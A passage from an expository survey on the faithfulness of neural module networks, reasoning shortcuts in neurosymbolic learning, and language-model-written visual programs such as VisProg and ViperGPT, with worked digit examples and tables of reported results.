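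In 2015, Andreas and colleagues expected modules to learn their intended functions by being reused in many layouts. Contextualised vectors weaken that argument because they let the same `find` behave differently in each question. The penalty prevents this, and the result suggests that reuse can then teach modules much of their intended functions.

### What a low score can mean

A module can get a low faithfulness score because it does another module's work or because it does its own work badly. The average score for `find[dogs]` was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Dogs are common in NLVR2 and safety pins are rare, so safety pins most likely scored low because the network had not learned to recognise them. Either problem misleads someone who reads the steps, but more pictures of safety pins would help only if the problem is poor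 recognition.

The attainable score of 0.89 separates the detector's failures from those of the modules. It is lower if the detector never proposed a box around a safety pin, because no module could then select it, but it stays the same if there was a suitable box and `find` failed to recognise its contents. The score does not distinguish poor recognition from a change of function.

Small objects are a problem for both. The correct boxes for `relocate`, which has to find things like tongues and spots, cover on average 7% of the picture, against 19% for `find`. Its attainable score is the lowest of the four, and the remedies did not improve it in the main results. Some of the annotations are also questionable. Grass and water are hard to put a box around, and one program marked as correct, for a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue out, looks for the brown dog twice.

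The comparison between designs is better evidence that work had moved between modules. All the versions used the same detector and the same pretrained LXMERT. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced the flexible `count`, the faithfulness score rose from 0.11 to 0.28 without any additional training in recognising objects. The flexible network also answered more questions correctly, so it was probably no worse at recognising what was in the pictures, but the output of its `find` didn't show this. Blanking out the other words didn't teach the network about objects either. The gain from pretraining is harder to interpret, because teaching `find` and `filter` to recognise things may have made them more accurate as well as changing how the modules divided the work.

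The apparent size of the improvement depends on the scoring method. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the calculation in three other ways, one of which did not penalise boxes that overlapped the right object by less than the required amount.

| Scoring method | Flexible `count` | Final network | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples (main results) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
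| Average over each use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, partial overlap not penalised | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The final network ranks first every time. With the first three methods, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand. But its lead ranges from 0.16 to 0.37, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

These scores do not test whether later steps use a module's output. `find` could mark every dog correctly while `count` worked out the total from the visual features instead. The version of `count` that adds probabilities cannot do this, because it receives only the probabilities from `find`. Those probabilities might still be meaningless, however. LXMERT could compute the answer "three" before any module ran, and `find` could then mark three arbitrary boxes. Comparing the boxes with the annotations would expose this.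 A direct test of the flexible `count` would be to change the output of `find` and see whether the answer changed, but Subramanian and colleagues do not report one.

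## Why correct answers do not fix what the parts mean, 2019 to 2026

Subramanian and colleagues found that particular features of their networks let modules do work meant for other modules. For example, their `count` module received too much information about the picture. A designer could remove all such features by writing every operation as exact code, giving each learned part only its own input and blocking every side path. Training on answers could still leave the parts with the wrong meanings, even with unlimited data.

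The theory of reasoning shortcuts addresses this problem in systems where a neural network recognises named concepts in the input and fixed rules compute the answer from them, as in the image systems of Mao and Yi. A reasoning shortcut gives the concepts unintended meanings under which the rules still yield the correct answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defined such shortcuts formally, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. In 2019 Jiang and Bansal had used the same term for a different problem, networks that answer two-step questions by matching keywords.

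### Six ways to read five digits

Suppose a network classifies images of handwritten digits, and exact code adds its outputs. Each training example gives two images and their correct sum, but not the digit each image shows. The only training pairs are 0+6=6, 2+8=10, 4+6=10 and 4+8=12.

If the network reads 0 as t, it must read 6 as 6 − t to get 0+6 right. To get 4+6 right, it must then read 4 as 4 + t. Similarly, 4+8 requires it to read 8 as 8 − t, and 2+8 then requires it to read 2 as 2 + t. All four sums come out right for any t from 0 to 5. With t = 6, the network would have to read 4 as 10, which is not a digit.

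| t | reads 0 as | reads 2 as | reads 4 as | reads 6 as | reads 8 as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Only the top row is intended, but every row gives the right answer for all four training pairs. With t = 5, inspecting the steps for 0+6 would show that the network read 5 and 1 and that the code added them correctly.

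Testing on new sums may not reveal the problem either. The readings of 0, 2 and 4 are too high by t and those of 6 and 8 are too low by t, so the errors cancel in any sum of one digit from each group. The unseen sums 0+8 and 2+6 therefore always come out right, but 2+4 comes out as 6 + 2t, which exposes the error.

### Why the training objective cannot choose

Training makes the right answer as probable as possible. For an input x with correct answer y, that probability is

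`p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y`

Here c is one assignment of values to the concepts, such as (4, 6), and β is the fixed rule, in this case addition. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* that a sum of 10 has nine such assignments, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The formula adds up their probabilities, so the result does not depend on how the network divides that total among them. A network that assigns probability 1 to (5, 5) scores as well as one that assigns probability 1 to (4, 6). Semantic parsers trained on answers had a similar problem with spurious programs, but their operations had fixed meanings and the program could vary.

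Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training data but differs from the true concepts. If g stands for the true concepts and α(g) for what the network reports in their place, α is a shortcut when

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)    for every g in the training data
α(g) ≠ g          for at least one g
```

This definition excludes ordinary recognition failures, which cause wrong answers that more training data could reduce. A network with a shortcut already has a perfect score, so there are no wrong answers for training to correct.

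Shortcuts can persist even when the training data contain every combination of concepts. In a driving example from the 2026 review, a car may go only if the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Of the eight combinations of these three yes/no concepts, one means go and seven mean stop. A network that can learn any relabelling can report any of the seven stop combinations in place of any other. So 7⁷ = 823,543 relabellings give perfect answers, and all but the correct one are shortcuts.

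One network outputs `red_light` whenever there is a pedestrian. The car stops correctly, but the explanation cites a red light that isn't there. The explanation reflects the computation, because the `red_light` concept did cause the stop, but the concept's name misleads the reader. Marconato and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the network only has to make correct decisions on familiar roads. It is dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when people are in the road. A formal proof that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true would also fail to guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians.

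### When the answers do fix the meanings

Shortcuts are impossible if every combination of concepts has its own answer and training covers all the combinations. For two yes/no concepts, the rule 2·C1 + C2 returns 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each answer identifies one combination. The rule "C1 or C2" returns the same answer for three of the four combinations, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly. Many useful rules also give the same answer for several combinations. With these rules, the answers can fix the meanings only if the training data or the design of the network rules out the other readings.

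Marconato and colleagues prove that if no relabelling of the kind defined above is a shortcut, any network with the best possible score has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. It also assumes that a system cannot become more certain of an answer by dividing its belief between concepts that lead to different answers. Systems that use the probability formula above meet this second condition.

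A simpler test applies when the network reads each part of the input separately with the same function. The test is to put the same value in every position of the rule and check whether each value gives a different answer. Addition passes because c + c is different for every c. Exclusive or, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal, fails because both (0, 0) and (1, 1) return 0. A network can therefore read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly every time.

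If a rule passes the test, a low error rate on answers also limits the error rate on concepts. With two images, the concept error is at most on the order of the square root of the answer error, because the test guarantees a wrong answer only when the network makes the same mistake on both images. If the network misreads one 4 in ten as a 5, it misreads both 4s that way in only about one 4+4 pair in a hundred.

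Addition passes this test, yet the four sums allowed six readings. The test's guarantee depends on pairs that show the same digit twice, and the four sums include none. Including 4+4=8 would force t to be 0.

### Checking a task before training

Shortcuts are defined by the rules and the concepts behind the training data, so designers who know both can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss, part of the benchmark collection rsbench, expresses this search as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has.

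In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative reading that fits is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and the fit is quick to check, but ruling out shortcuts requires excluding every alternative. No known method does this quickly for all tasks. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which researchers believe to be harder still, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

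These results describe the worst case, and many tasks are easier. Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether the constraints allow only the intended reading, and tested it on tasks from eight benchmark domains. They focused on readings that give every concept a different value.

A quick check for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and see whether all the answers stay right. If they do, the task has a shortcut, but a task can pass this check and still have one. In the digit example, the readings with t = 0 and t = 5 both keep the five digits distinct but differ on every digit, so no single swap turns one into the other.

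When constraints leave several readings, labels can identify the intended one. In favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case every concept still in doubt needs a label. One of the paper's examples uses four digits, 0 to 3, and the sums 0+3=3 and 1+2=3, which leave eight readings with distinct values. Fixing the reading of 1 also fixes that of 2, so two readings remain. The paper gives the number remaining as four, which is correct only if different digits may share a reading.

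### What the remedies remove

For the four sums of the digit example, one can count exactly how many readings each remedy leaves.

| Training set-up | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The network reads both images together | 3,969 |
| It reads each image separately | 6 |
| Separately, and it must redraw each image from its reading | 2 (t = 0 or 5) |
| Separately, and it also predicts whether the first number is larger | 2 (t = 0 or 1) |
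| Separately, with both of these additions | 1 |
| Separately, and it also predicts the product | 1 |
| Separately, with the correct label for one digit | 1 |

Reading each image separately makes the largest difference. A network that sees both images at once can treat each pair as a unit and report any two digits with the right sum. Seven pairs of digits add up to 6, nine to 10 and seven to 12, so four image pairs with sums of 6, 10, 10 and 12 allow 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 combinations of readings. A network that sees one image at a time has to read a 4 the same way in 4+6 and 4+8. But this approach requires separating the objects first, which is trivial for two images of single digits, while a street scene needs an object detector that also makes mistakes.

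Redrawing, which researchers call reconstruction, rules out readings that merge two digits. With t = 3, for example, the network reads both 0 and 6 as 3, so the reading does not determine which digit to draw. With t = 5, all the readings are wrong but distinct, so the network can still redraw each digit and reconstruction does not rule these readings out. Reconstruction is difficult for photographs of streets because the network would have to redraw the pedestrian separately from the background.

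A second task helps if it distinguishes between the remaining readings. Asking for the product of 0 and 6 leaves only t = 0, because the answer is 0 and t(6 − t) is 0 for no other t in the permitted range. Asking whether the first number is larger still permits t = 1, where the network reads both 4 and 6 as 5 and correctly answers that 4 is not larger. Using another set of digits, Marconato and colleagues also find that products exclude every shortcut but comparisons do not. They add that nobody has a general method for constructing tasks that exclude shortcuts.

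Concept labels are the most direct remedy. One labelled digit is enough here because the sums connect all five. A label helps much less when a network reads both images together. Even if the network learns the correct digits for 0+6, it still has 9 × 9 × 7 = 567 ways to read the other three pairs. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts. Marconato and Teso had already discussed the limitations of both reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023).

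### Experiments in 2026

Galván-López and colleagues tested how much a single labelled image per concept can do. For each training pair, their system considers combinations of digits with the right sum and scores them by how closely the images resemble the labelled examples. The probability of reading an image x as concept c is

`p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − z(c)‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − z(c′)‖²)`

where f(x) is the network's vector for the image, z(c) is the average vector for altered copies of the labelled image of c, and the sum runs over all concepts c′. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the average for 4 and 3 from the average for 5, it is e² or about 7.4 times as likely to be a 4. Training then moves the network's readings toward the combinations with the highest scores.

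In MNIST-EvenOdd, each training pair has two even or two odd digits, and each test pair has one even and one odd digit. The system read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible combinations without labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. These are averages over ten runs.

Most of this improvement probably comes from the labelled images. A 2025 method that also used one labelled image per concept, but needed a training loss designed for each task, recovered the concepts about as well. The new method's contribution is a single loss that works for all the tasks, and the method reduced training time per pass through the data by up to half.

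This approach needs concepts that form separate groups. Handwritten digits suit it because images of the same digit look alike, but pedestrians vary much more. In the 2026 review's table of remedies, no remedy tested on the driving data prevented all shortcuts. The tested remedies included concept labels and labelled examples of this kind. The table lists no tests on any of its tasks for several other remedies, such as editing the rules.

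Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, changed how the network connects to the rules. One of their tests, MNIST-Half, trains on 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network limited to the digits 0 to 4 can get all four sums right through a shortcut, by reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. They report that shortcuts became much less common when each network output corresponded to exactly one logical statement.

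However, the printed rules for this task contain more information than addition does. When the sum is 5, they penalise the network unless it reads the images as 2 and 3, in that order. Since each sum in the training data belongs to only one pair, such rules effectively give the network the label of each image. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this information rather than from the way the network connects to the rules.

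Takemura and Inoue also tested a network that had no labels for the digit 6, only a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6 if it never classifies an upside-down image as a 9.

### Networks that report their doubts

Even if no remedy removes all the shortcuts, a network can still indicate which of its concepts the training data leave ambiguous. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading belief evenly over the readings that the data cannot distinguish. With the four sums, the network should assign an image of 0 a probability of 1/6 for each digit from 0 to 5.

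Many systems cannot do this because they treat the concepts in an input as independent of one another. If such a network, given the pair 0+6, spread its probability over 0 to 5 for one image and over 1 to 6 for the other, the two readings would add up to 6 only one time in six. Training therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading, and it becomes confident in that reading even when it is wrong.

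The bears method avoids this by training several networks to answer correctly while encouraging them to differ in their concepts. Averaging their outputs keeps the answers correct and makes the values uncertain for concepts on which the networks disagree. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights and disagree about pedestrians and red lights. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks were enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts over several steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on bears both in how well its confidence fitted its accuracy and in recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

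Neither method corrects a wrong concept by itself, but the uncertainty shows where labels would be most useful. In the digit example, a label for any of the five uncertain digits would determine the other four. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### How far this applies to module networks

The theory fits module networks best where fixed rules combine the outputs of learned parts. In the simplest image network of Subramanian and colleagues, `find` and `filter` each give every object a number, and fixed code multiplies each object's two numbers and adds the products. If the numbers in the three-dog example are all 0 or 1, the total is 2 when two of the dogs get a 1 from both modules and the third gets a 0 from at least one. There are three choices for the third dog and three ways for it to get its 0,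 so nine of the 64 possible assignments give the right count. The collapsed run, in which `find` marked only the black dogs, is one of the eight unintended assignments that do so.

Andreas and colleagues expected reuse to teach modules their functions, and the theory also makes that expectation more precise. Each new layout is another task that uses the same concepts, so it can rule out meanings that earlier layouts allowed. Reuse works if the layouts together leave only one meaning, and whether they do depends on the questions. In the experiment with paired field-goal questions, the gain likewise depended on which questions were paired. The argument also requires `find` to keep the same meaning in every question, which contextualised representations do not guarantee.

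Modules such as `relocate`, `describe` and the flexible `count` fit less well, because they have to learn their operations too. The closest existing theory covers models that learn both their concepts and the rule that combines them. Marconato and colleagues call the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts and note that they can be far more numerous. In one example, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. It trains on every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. If it codes odd as 1 and even as 0, it can learn to subtract the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for every training combination, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing one.

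Here both the concepts and the rule are wrong. The model records only whether each digit is odd or even, and its rule fails for the missing combination. Marconato and colleagues report that labels can make the concepts accurate without recovering the right rule. In a module network, annotations could likewise teach `find` to mark the right objects while `count` learned an operation that worked only for the training questions. The flexible `count` can also bypass the concepts entirely, so the theory applies less closely to it.

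The definition of a shortcut assumes perfect scores, and real module networks are also far from achieving them. Subramanian and colleagues' networks were right about roughly 70% of the sentences about photographs. At that accuracy, the theory provides no way to distinguish unintended meanings from poor recognition.

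## Programs written by language models over pretrained modules, 2022 to 2026

The modules in a module network were trained together from answers, so a `find` module could end up doing work meant for a `filter` module. By late 2022 designers could avoid this joint training by having a large language model write the program and having each step call a network that someone else had already trained. Language models could write short programs after seeing a few examples, and pretrained networks could find objects from a short description or answer simple questions about a picture.

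### Code in place of layouts

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) built such a system, VisProg, in *Visual Programming*. They gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a few questions with hand-written programs, then a new question to write a program for. One hand-written program answers "Is the vehicle in the top of the image?" It first calls `Loc` to get a box around the top of the image, and `Crop` cuts out that part. A second `Loc` looks for a vehicle there, and `Count` counts the boxes it returns. `Eval` then returns "yes" if the count is above 0 and "no" if it is 0.

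GPT-3 writes the program without seeing the picture. Each line calls a module and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. `Loc` calls a pretrained object detector and returns boxes, while `Crop`, `Count` and `Eval` are ordinary code.

On a sample of GQA, the collection of many-step questions about photographs, VisProg answered 50.5% correctly by taking a majority vote over five runs with different examples in the prompt. A single run scored 48.2% with randomly chosen examples and 50.0% with a carefully chosen set. ViLT, the question-answering network that VisProg calls for simple sub-questions, scored 47.8% when given the whole questions.

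VisProg also displays the result of every step. Gupta and Kembhavi used these displays to reword instructions for editing pictures, which raised the success rate from 59.8% to 66.4%. Seeing the steps evidently helped them locate faults, though some of the gain may have come simply from trying a second wording.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) lets a language model, Codex, write unrestricted Python. Codex receives a list of functions with descriptions and examples of their use, but not their code. The functions call GLIP to detect objects, X-VLM to check their properties, MiDaS to estimate depth, BLIP-2 to answer questions about an image and GPT-3 to supply general knowledge.

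### Sharing out the muffins

One of ViperGPT's published examples pairs a photograph of two children and some muffins with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" Codex wrote a four-line program. The table gives the main part of each line and what happens when it runs.

| Line | Main part | What runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ImagePatch(image)` | Python prepares the photograph for the other functions | the whole image |
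| 2 | `find("muffin")` | GLIP looks for muffins | 8 boxes |
| 3 | `find("kid")` | GLIP looks for kids | 2 boxes |
| 4 | `len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches)` | Python counts both lists and divides | 8 // 2 = 4 |

The program shows that Codex interpreted "fair" as an equal split. Because `//` divides and drops any remainder, nine muffins would also give 4, so the right answer doesn't prove that GLIP found exactly eight. If it had found only seven, the answer would have been 3, and anyone looking at the boxes could have traced the mistake to the second line.

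### What "by construction" covers

Surís and colleagues cite the 2018 experiments on systematic generalisation and the 2020 finding that modules often did not perform the tasks they were named for. They then write that their own approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

This is partly true. The Python interpreter runs each line as written, so `len` always counts and the division uses exactly the two numbers named on line 4. `find` receives only the word "muffin", with no information about kids or fairness. GLIP's pretrained weights also stay fixed, so it can't adapt to the steps that follow it.

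This removes the causes of the collapsed run in the black-dogs example. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, give a ViperGPT program for the question "How many black cats are in the image?" It calls `find('cat')` and then checks each cat with `verify_property('cat', 'black')`. The detector never receives the word "black", so nothing in its input restricts it to black cats. But this depends on how the program divides the question, and one example in ViperGPT's prompt searches for a `"black cup"` in a single call.

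An interpreter can run a program that does not express the question. *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a script that GPT-3.5 wrote for "Do both the people have the same gender". The script locates the people, but then crops the same person twice, asks a question-answering model for the gender each time and compares the two answers. Every line runs as written, but if the model gives the same answer both times, the script returns "yes" for any picture, which is correct whenever the two people do have the same gender.

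The interpreter also does not guarantee that a called model returns what the function's name describes. For example, `find("muffin")` may return cupcakes. Surís and colleagues consider it impractical to check every module's output because nobody has labelled the correct outputs. Subramanian and colleagues had collected labels of this kind in 2020. Without such labels, module-wise faithfulness remains unmeasured.

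Surís and colleagues tested whether the programs used the modules' outputs. They replaced one function at a time with a version that gives no information, such as a `find` that always returns the whole image, and measured how far performance fell. In locating an object from a description, the vision models and the Python operations were about equally important. A large drop after replacing `find` shows that later steps depend on it, but not that it returned the right objects.

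ViperGPT's program faithfully shows which functions ran and what they passed to each other. The computation inside each call is as hidden as in any other network, so the program explains less when a single call handles more of the question.

### A function that can answer the whole question

The function `simple_query` sends a question and an image to BLIP-2, which can answer many of the test questions by itself. An example in ViperGPT's prompt for GQA begins

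```
man_patches = image_patch.find("man")
if len(man_patches) == 0:
    return image_patch.simple_query(
        "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?")
```

The remaining lines find the backpacks and compare their positions with the man's. If GLIP doesn't detect the man, these lines don't run and BLIP-2 answers the original question. The prompt also instructs Codex to send questions about relations, such as "What is in front of the horse?", directly to BLIP-2.

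For questions that need outside knowledge, another example queries BLIP-2 about what is happening in the picture and passes the reply to GPT-3. It also sends the full question directly to BLIP-2, and another function produces an answer from the two guesses. The direct query is a side path much like the question-reading network of 2015, but it is visible in the code.

`simple_query` can therefore serve as a catch-all, like the `extract-answer` module in earlier text networks. It does less damage, because the other modules are already trained and bypassing them doesn't make them worse. But if BLIP-2 has answered the whole question, the program no longer explains the answer. A reader also needs the record of the run, since the code alone doesn't show which branch was taken. In VLAgent, a 2025 system by Xu and colleagues, even the script's wording can be misleading, because the `CROP` function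 returns the entire picture if the detector found nothing to crop.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2. They gave Codex the full set of image functions for every dataset, whereas Surís and colleagues had chosen a different set for each. They scored answers both by the standard method, which matches words, and by asking a language model whether each answer was acceptable. The table gives both scores, in per cent, for GQA and for OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge.

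| System | GQA, standard | GQA, judged | OK-VQA, standard | OK-VQA, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, as first reported | 44.7 | | 45.9 | |
| ViperGPT, as first reported | 48.1 | | 51.9 | |
| BLIP-2, new run | 41.9 | 51.1 | 40.8 | 59.5 |
| ViperGPT, full set of functions | 44.0 | 52.6 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| … without BLIP-2 | 31.8 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 49.6 |
| … with only BLIP-2 | 39.0 | 47.8 | 36.4 | 53.8 |

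With the full set of functions, ViperGPT went from leading BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points on the standard scores to trailing it by 0.8. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the original lead probably came from choosing modules for each task. These figures overstate the fall, because the 8.7 points compare ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2 that did worse than the published one. Against the published BLIP-2 scores, ViperGPT led by 4.7 points. The original prompts for each task were also unavailable, so their examples may have mattered as well as the choice of modules.

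Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 84% of its score on four datasets with free-form answers, as graded by a language model, and 87% of its accuracy on two multiple-choice datasets. Khandelwal and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since other modules seem to fill the gap. By the standard word-matching score, ViperGPT kept only about 44% on the four free-form datasets. Word matching is too strict for free-form answers, and when Khandelwal and colleagues checked cases where the two methods disagreed, the language model was right 93% of the time. But the grader was the same version of GPT-3 that supplies ViperGPT with general knowledge, and without BLIP-2, more of the answers presumably come from that model. GPT-3 could also guess some answers from the question alone. Testing it without the pictures would show how much of the 84% this explains.

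With BLIP-2 as its only module, the system kept 95% of its judged score and did better on multiple choice than with all its modules. Khandelwal and colleagues note that the resulting programs often just pass the question to BLIP-2 in one step.

They also replaced the code with plain English. A language model sent follow-up questions to BLIP-2, one at a time, until it was ready to give the final answer. This method reached 92% of the BLIP-2-only programs' performance on open-ended questions and beat them by 4 and 17 points on the two multiple-choice tests. Exact code therefore contributed little to accuracy on these datasets.

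Writing a program helps more when a question calls for an exact operation, such as counting. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) ran ViperGPT with programs written by CodeLlama-7B, a small open model for writing code. On TallyQA, a collection of counting questions, the programs answered 45.4% correctly, compared with 29.9% for the underlying vision-language model alone. On GQA, the programs did slightly worse than the model alone, at 43.1% against 44.7%.

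### Wrong programs behind right answers

Wu and colleagues examined 100 examples from each of three collections and attributed 58% of all errors to the logic of the program. The share ranged from 49% to 62% across the collections, and most of the remaining errors came from the vision models. Gupta and Kembhavi had found wrong programs in 16% of the GQA questions they inspected, more than any other source of error. Both analyses looked for the causes of wrong answers, so their figures leave out wrong programs that happened to produce the right answer.

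In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 programs by CodeLlama-7B that had answered GQA questions correctly, and found that 33% of the programs were wrong. One sentence in the preprint instead gives 33% as the share of correct programs. That must be a slip, because the same sentence equates 70% of the incorrect programs with 23% of the total, which works only if 33 programs were incorrect. The abstract of the conference version, *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), also gives 33% as the share of incorrect programs.

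Wu and colleagues made a similar check on programs they had collected as training data, again 100 for each collection.

| Collection | Form of the answer | Wrong programs among those with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | number | 13% |
| GQA | word or phrase | 16% |
| RefCOCO | box around an object | 19% |
| NLVR2 | true or false | 40% |

The high figure for NLVR2 is what one would expect from true-or-false answers, which had caused the same problem for semantic parsers.

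The two figures for GQA, 33% and 16%, differ by more than chance would easily explain, although CodeLlama-7B wrote the programs in both cases. The people checking the programs may have applied different standards, because it is not always clear whether a program expresses a question, for instance if it passes half of the question to BLIP-2. By either count, a right answer on GQA is far from proof of a right program, even though nobody had trained CodeLlama on these answers. Spurious programs can arise without any reward for them, when a model writes a plausible program that omits something.

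### Pictures drawn to test a program

Pasupat and Liang had exposed spurious programs by running them on altered tables. Panagopoulou and colleagues do the same with images, and nobody has to annotate anything. A language model reads the question and writes captions for imaginary pictures, each with the answer the question should receive. The system keeps at least one caption for every possible answer it has proposed, then adds captions that differ as much as possible. A text-to-image model draws the pictures, and each candidate program runs on all of them. The program's score is the average result,

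`S(p) = (1/K) Σ h(i)`

where K is the number of tests and h(i) is 1 if the program gives the expected answer to test i and 0 if it gives another. A program that crashes receives a small negative value.

Suppose a program for "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?" checks only whether there is a backpack. It still answers correctly if the photograph shows one to the right of the man. The tests might be two pictures with a backpack to the right of the man, one with a backpack to the left of him and one with no backpack. The program fails only on the picture with the backpack to the left, so it scores 0.75, while a program that compares positions should score 1.

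The second score is uncertain because a correct program can fail a test. A language model supplies the expected answers, whereas people answered the questions about altered tables in Pasupat and Liang's work. The text-to-image model may put the backpack on the wrong side, and GLIP may fail to find the man in a drawn picture. One therefore can't tell from a low score which component was at fault.

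Choosing the program with the highest score raised accuracy by an average of 11.4% across two language models and three collections. It also produced 40% fewer programs that were right for the wrong reasons. If that reduction applies to the 33% found earlier, about one right answer in five would still come from a wrong program.

The scores can also train the language model. The usual reward depends only on whether the program's answer is correct, as it did for semantic parsers. Panagopoulou and colleagues replace it with

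`R(p) = 1 if S(p) ≥ θ, and S(p) otherwise`

where θ is a pass mark. The careless backpack program would earn the full reward under the usual rule, but only 0.75 here if the pass mark is higher than that. Training with the new reward gave results 1.3 points better on average than the usual one, although it never uses the correct answers.

A program that falls below the pass mark can also trigger a refusal. According to the project page for *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, as few as 2% of the programs that passed their tests answered wrongly. After a refusal, the paper's system passes the question to a network that answers without a program. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but it leaves the reader without steps for the questions that were hardest to turn into code.

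### Checkers and debuggers

Simpler tests check only the form of the result. In *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes code that checks the type, format and meaning of a program's output, for instance whether the answer to a question about colour is a colour. With the open model Llama3-8B, this raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6 points, to 46.1%. A program that reports the colour of the wrong object would still pass.

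VDebugger, built by Wu and colleagues, records every line that a program runs and how the variables change. A trained model called the critic uses this record to classify the program as correct or incorrect and to mark the faulty part, which a second model rewrites. In one example, the question is whether some skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The program returns "yes" even though its list of colours contains two different values, so the critic can locate the fault in the last line without access to the image.

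To train the critic, Wu and colleagues needed pairs of correct and faulty programs. They took programs that had given the right answer, deleted a random part of each and had a language model fill in the gap. Since the model would usually restore the original, they blocked its most probable choice at points where it was not very confident. If it gave `==` a probability of 0.6, `!=` 0.3 and `>` 0.1, blocking `==` would leave `!=` with 0.75 and `>` with 0.25. On TallyQA, this raised the share of attempts that produced a wrong answer from 3.7% to 38.9%.

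The weak point is the set of programs counted as correct, shown in the table above. About 25,000 programs for NLVR2 gave the right answer. If 40% of them were spurious, the critic was trained on about 10,000 wrong programs labelled as correct. It would then tend to rate similar programs as correct, and a higher score on answers wouldn't reveal this.

The critic correctly judged whether the answer was right for 67% to 81% of programs, depending on the collection. Repairs succeeded less often, at rates from 10% to 57%. VDebugger raised performance by up to 3.2 points with programs from CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B. On GQA, it raised the score of the CodeLlama-7B programs from 43.1% to 46.3%, above that of the vision-language model alone.

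VLAgent checks the script before running it. One component finds calls to modules or inputs that don't exist, and another looks for faults in the logic. In the example with two people, its script stores both boxes in a list, crops each one and asks about each crop separately, so it compares two different people. A record of the faulty run would have looked consistent, with two identical genders and the answer "yes", so a checker has to read the code or look at the crops to find the mistake.

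After running the program, VLAgent compares the program's answer with evidence from other methods, including image captions and a group of models, and returns the answer with the highest confidence. For four image collections, Xu and colleagues report accuracy 3% to 40% above that of earlier systems without task-specific training. But if the returned answer comes from another method, the repaired script does not show the steps that produced it.

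### Rules over described scenes

Other systems use the vision model only to describe what is in the picture and leave all the reasoning to a program. Yi and colleagues did this in 2018 with a table of objects, but they had to train a vision network on CLEVR's shapes to produce it. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (Wust, 2026) replaces that specialised network with a general vision-language model. The model produces structured descriptions of the images, and the system turns these into logical programs that can run on other images. The tasks are inductive, meaning the system has to work out a rule from examples.

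In this design, no function can answer the whole question, because the vision model supplies only descriptions. The program still depends on those descriptions. If the model describes an orange cube as red, the program will treat it as red, so a rule about "red" will mean something slightly different from what a reader expects.

More than one rule may also fit the examples. If every picture that fits the hidden rule contains a red cube, and no other picture contains anything red or any cube, then "contains something red" and "contains a cube" both fit every example. Either program runs exactly as written and reads as a clear explanation, but telling which one is right would require a picture of, for example, a blue cube or a red ball.

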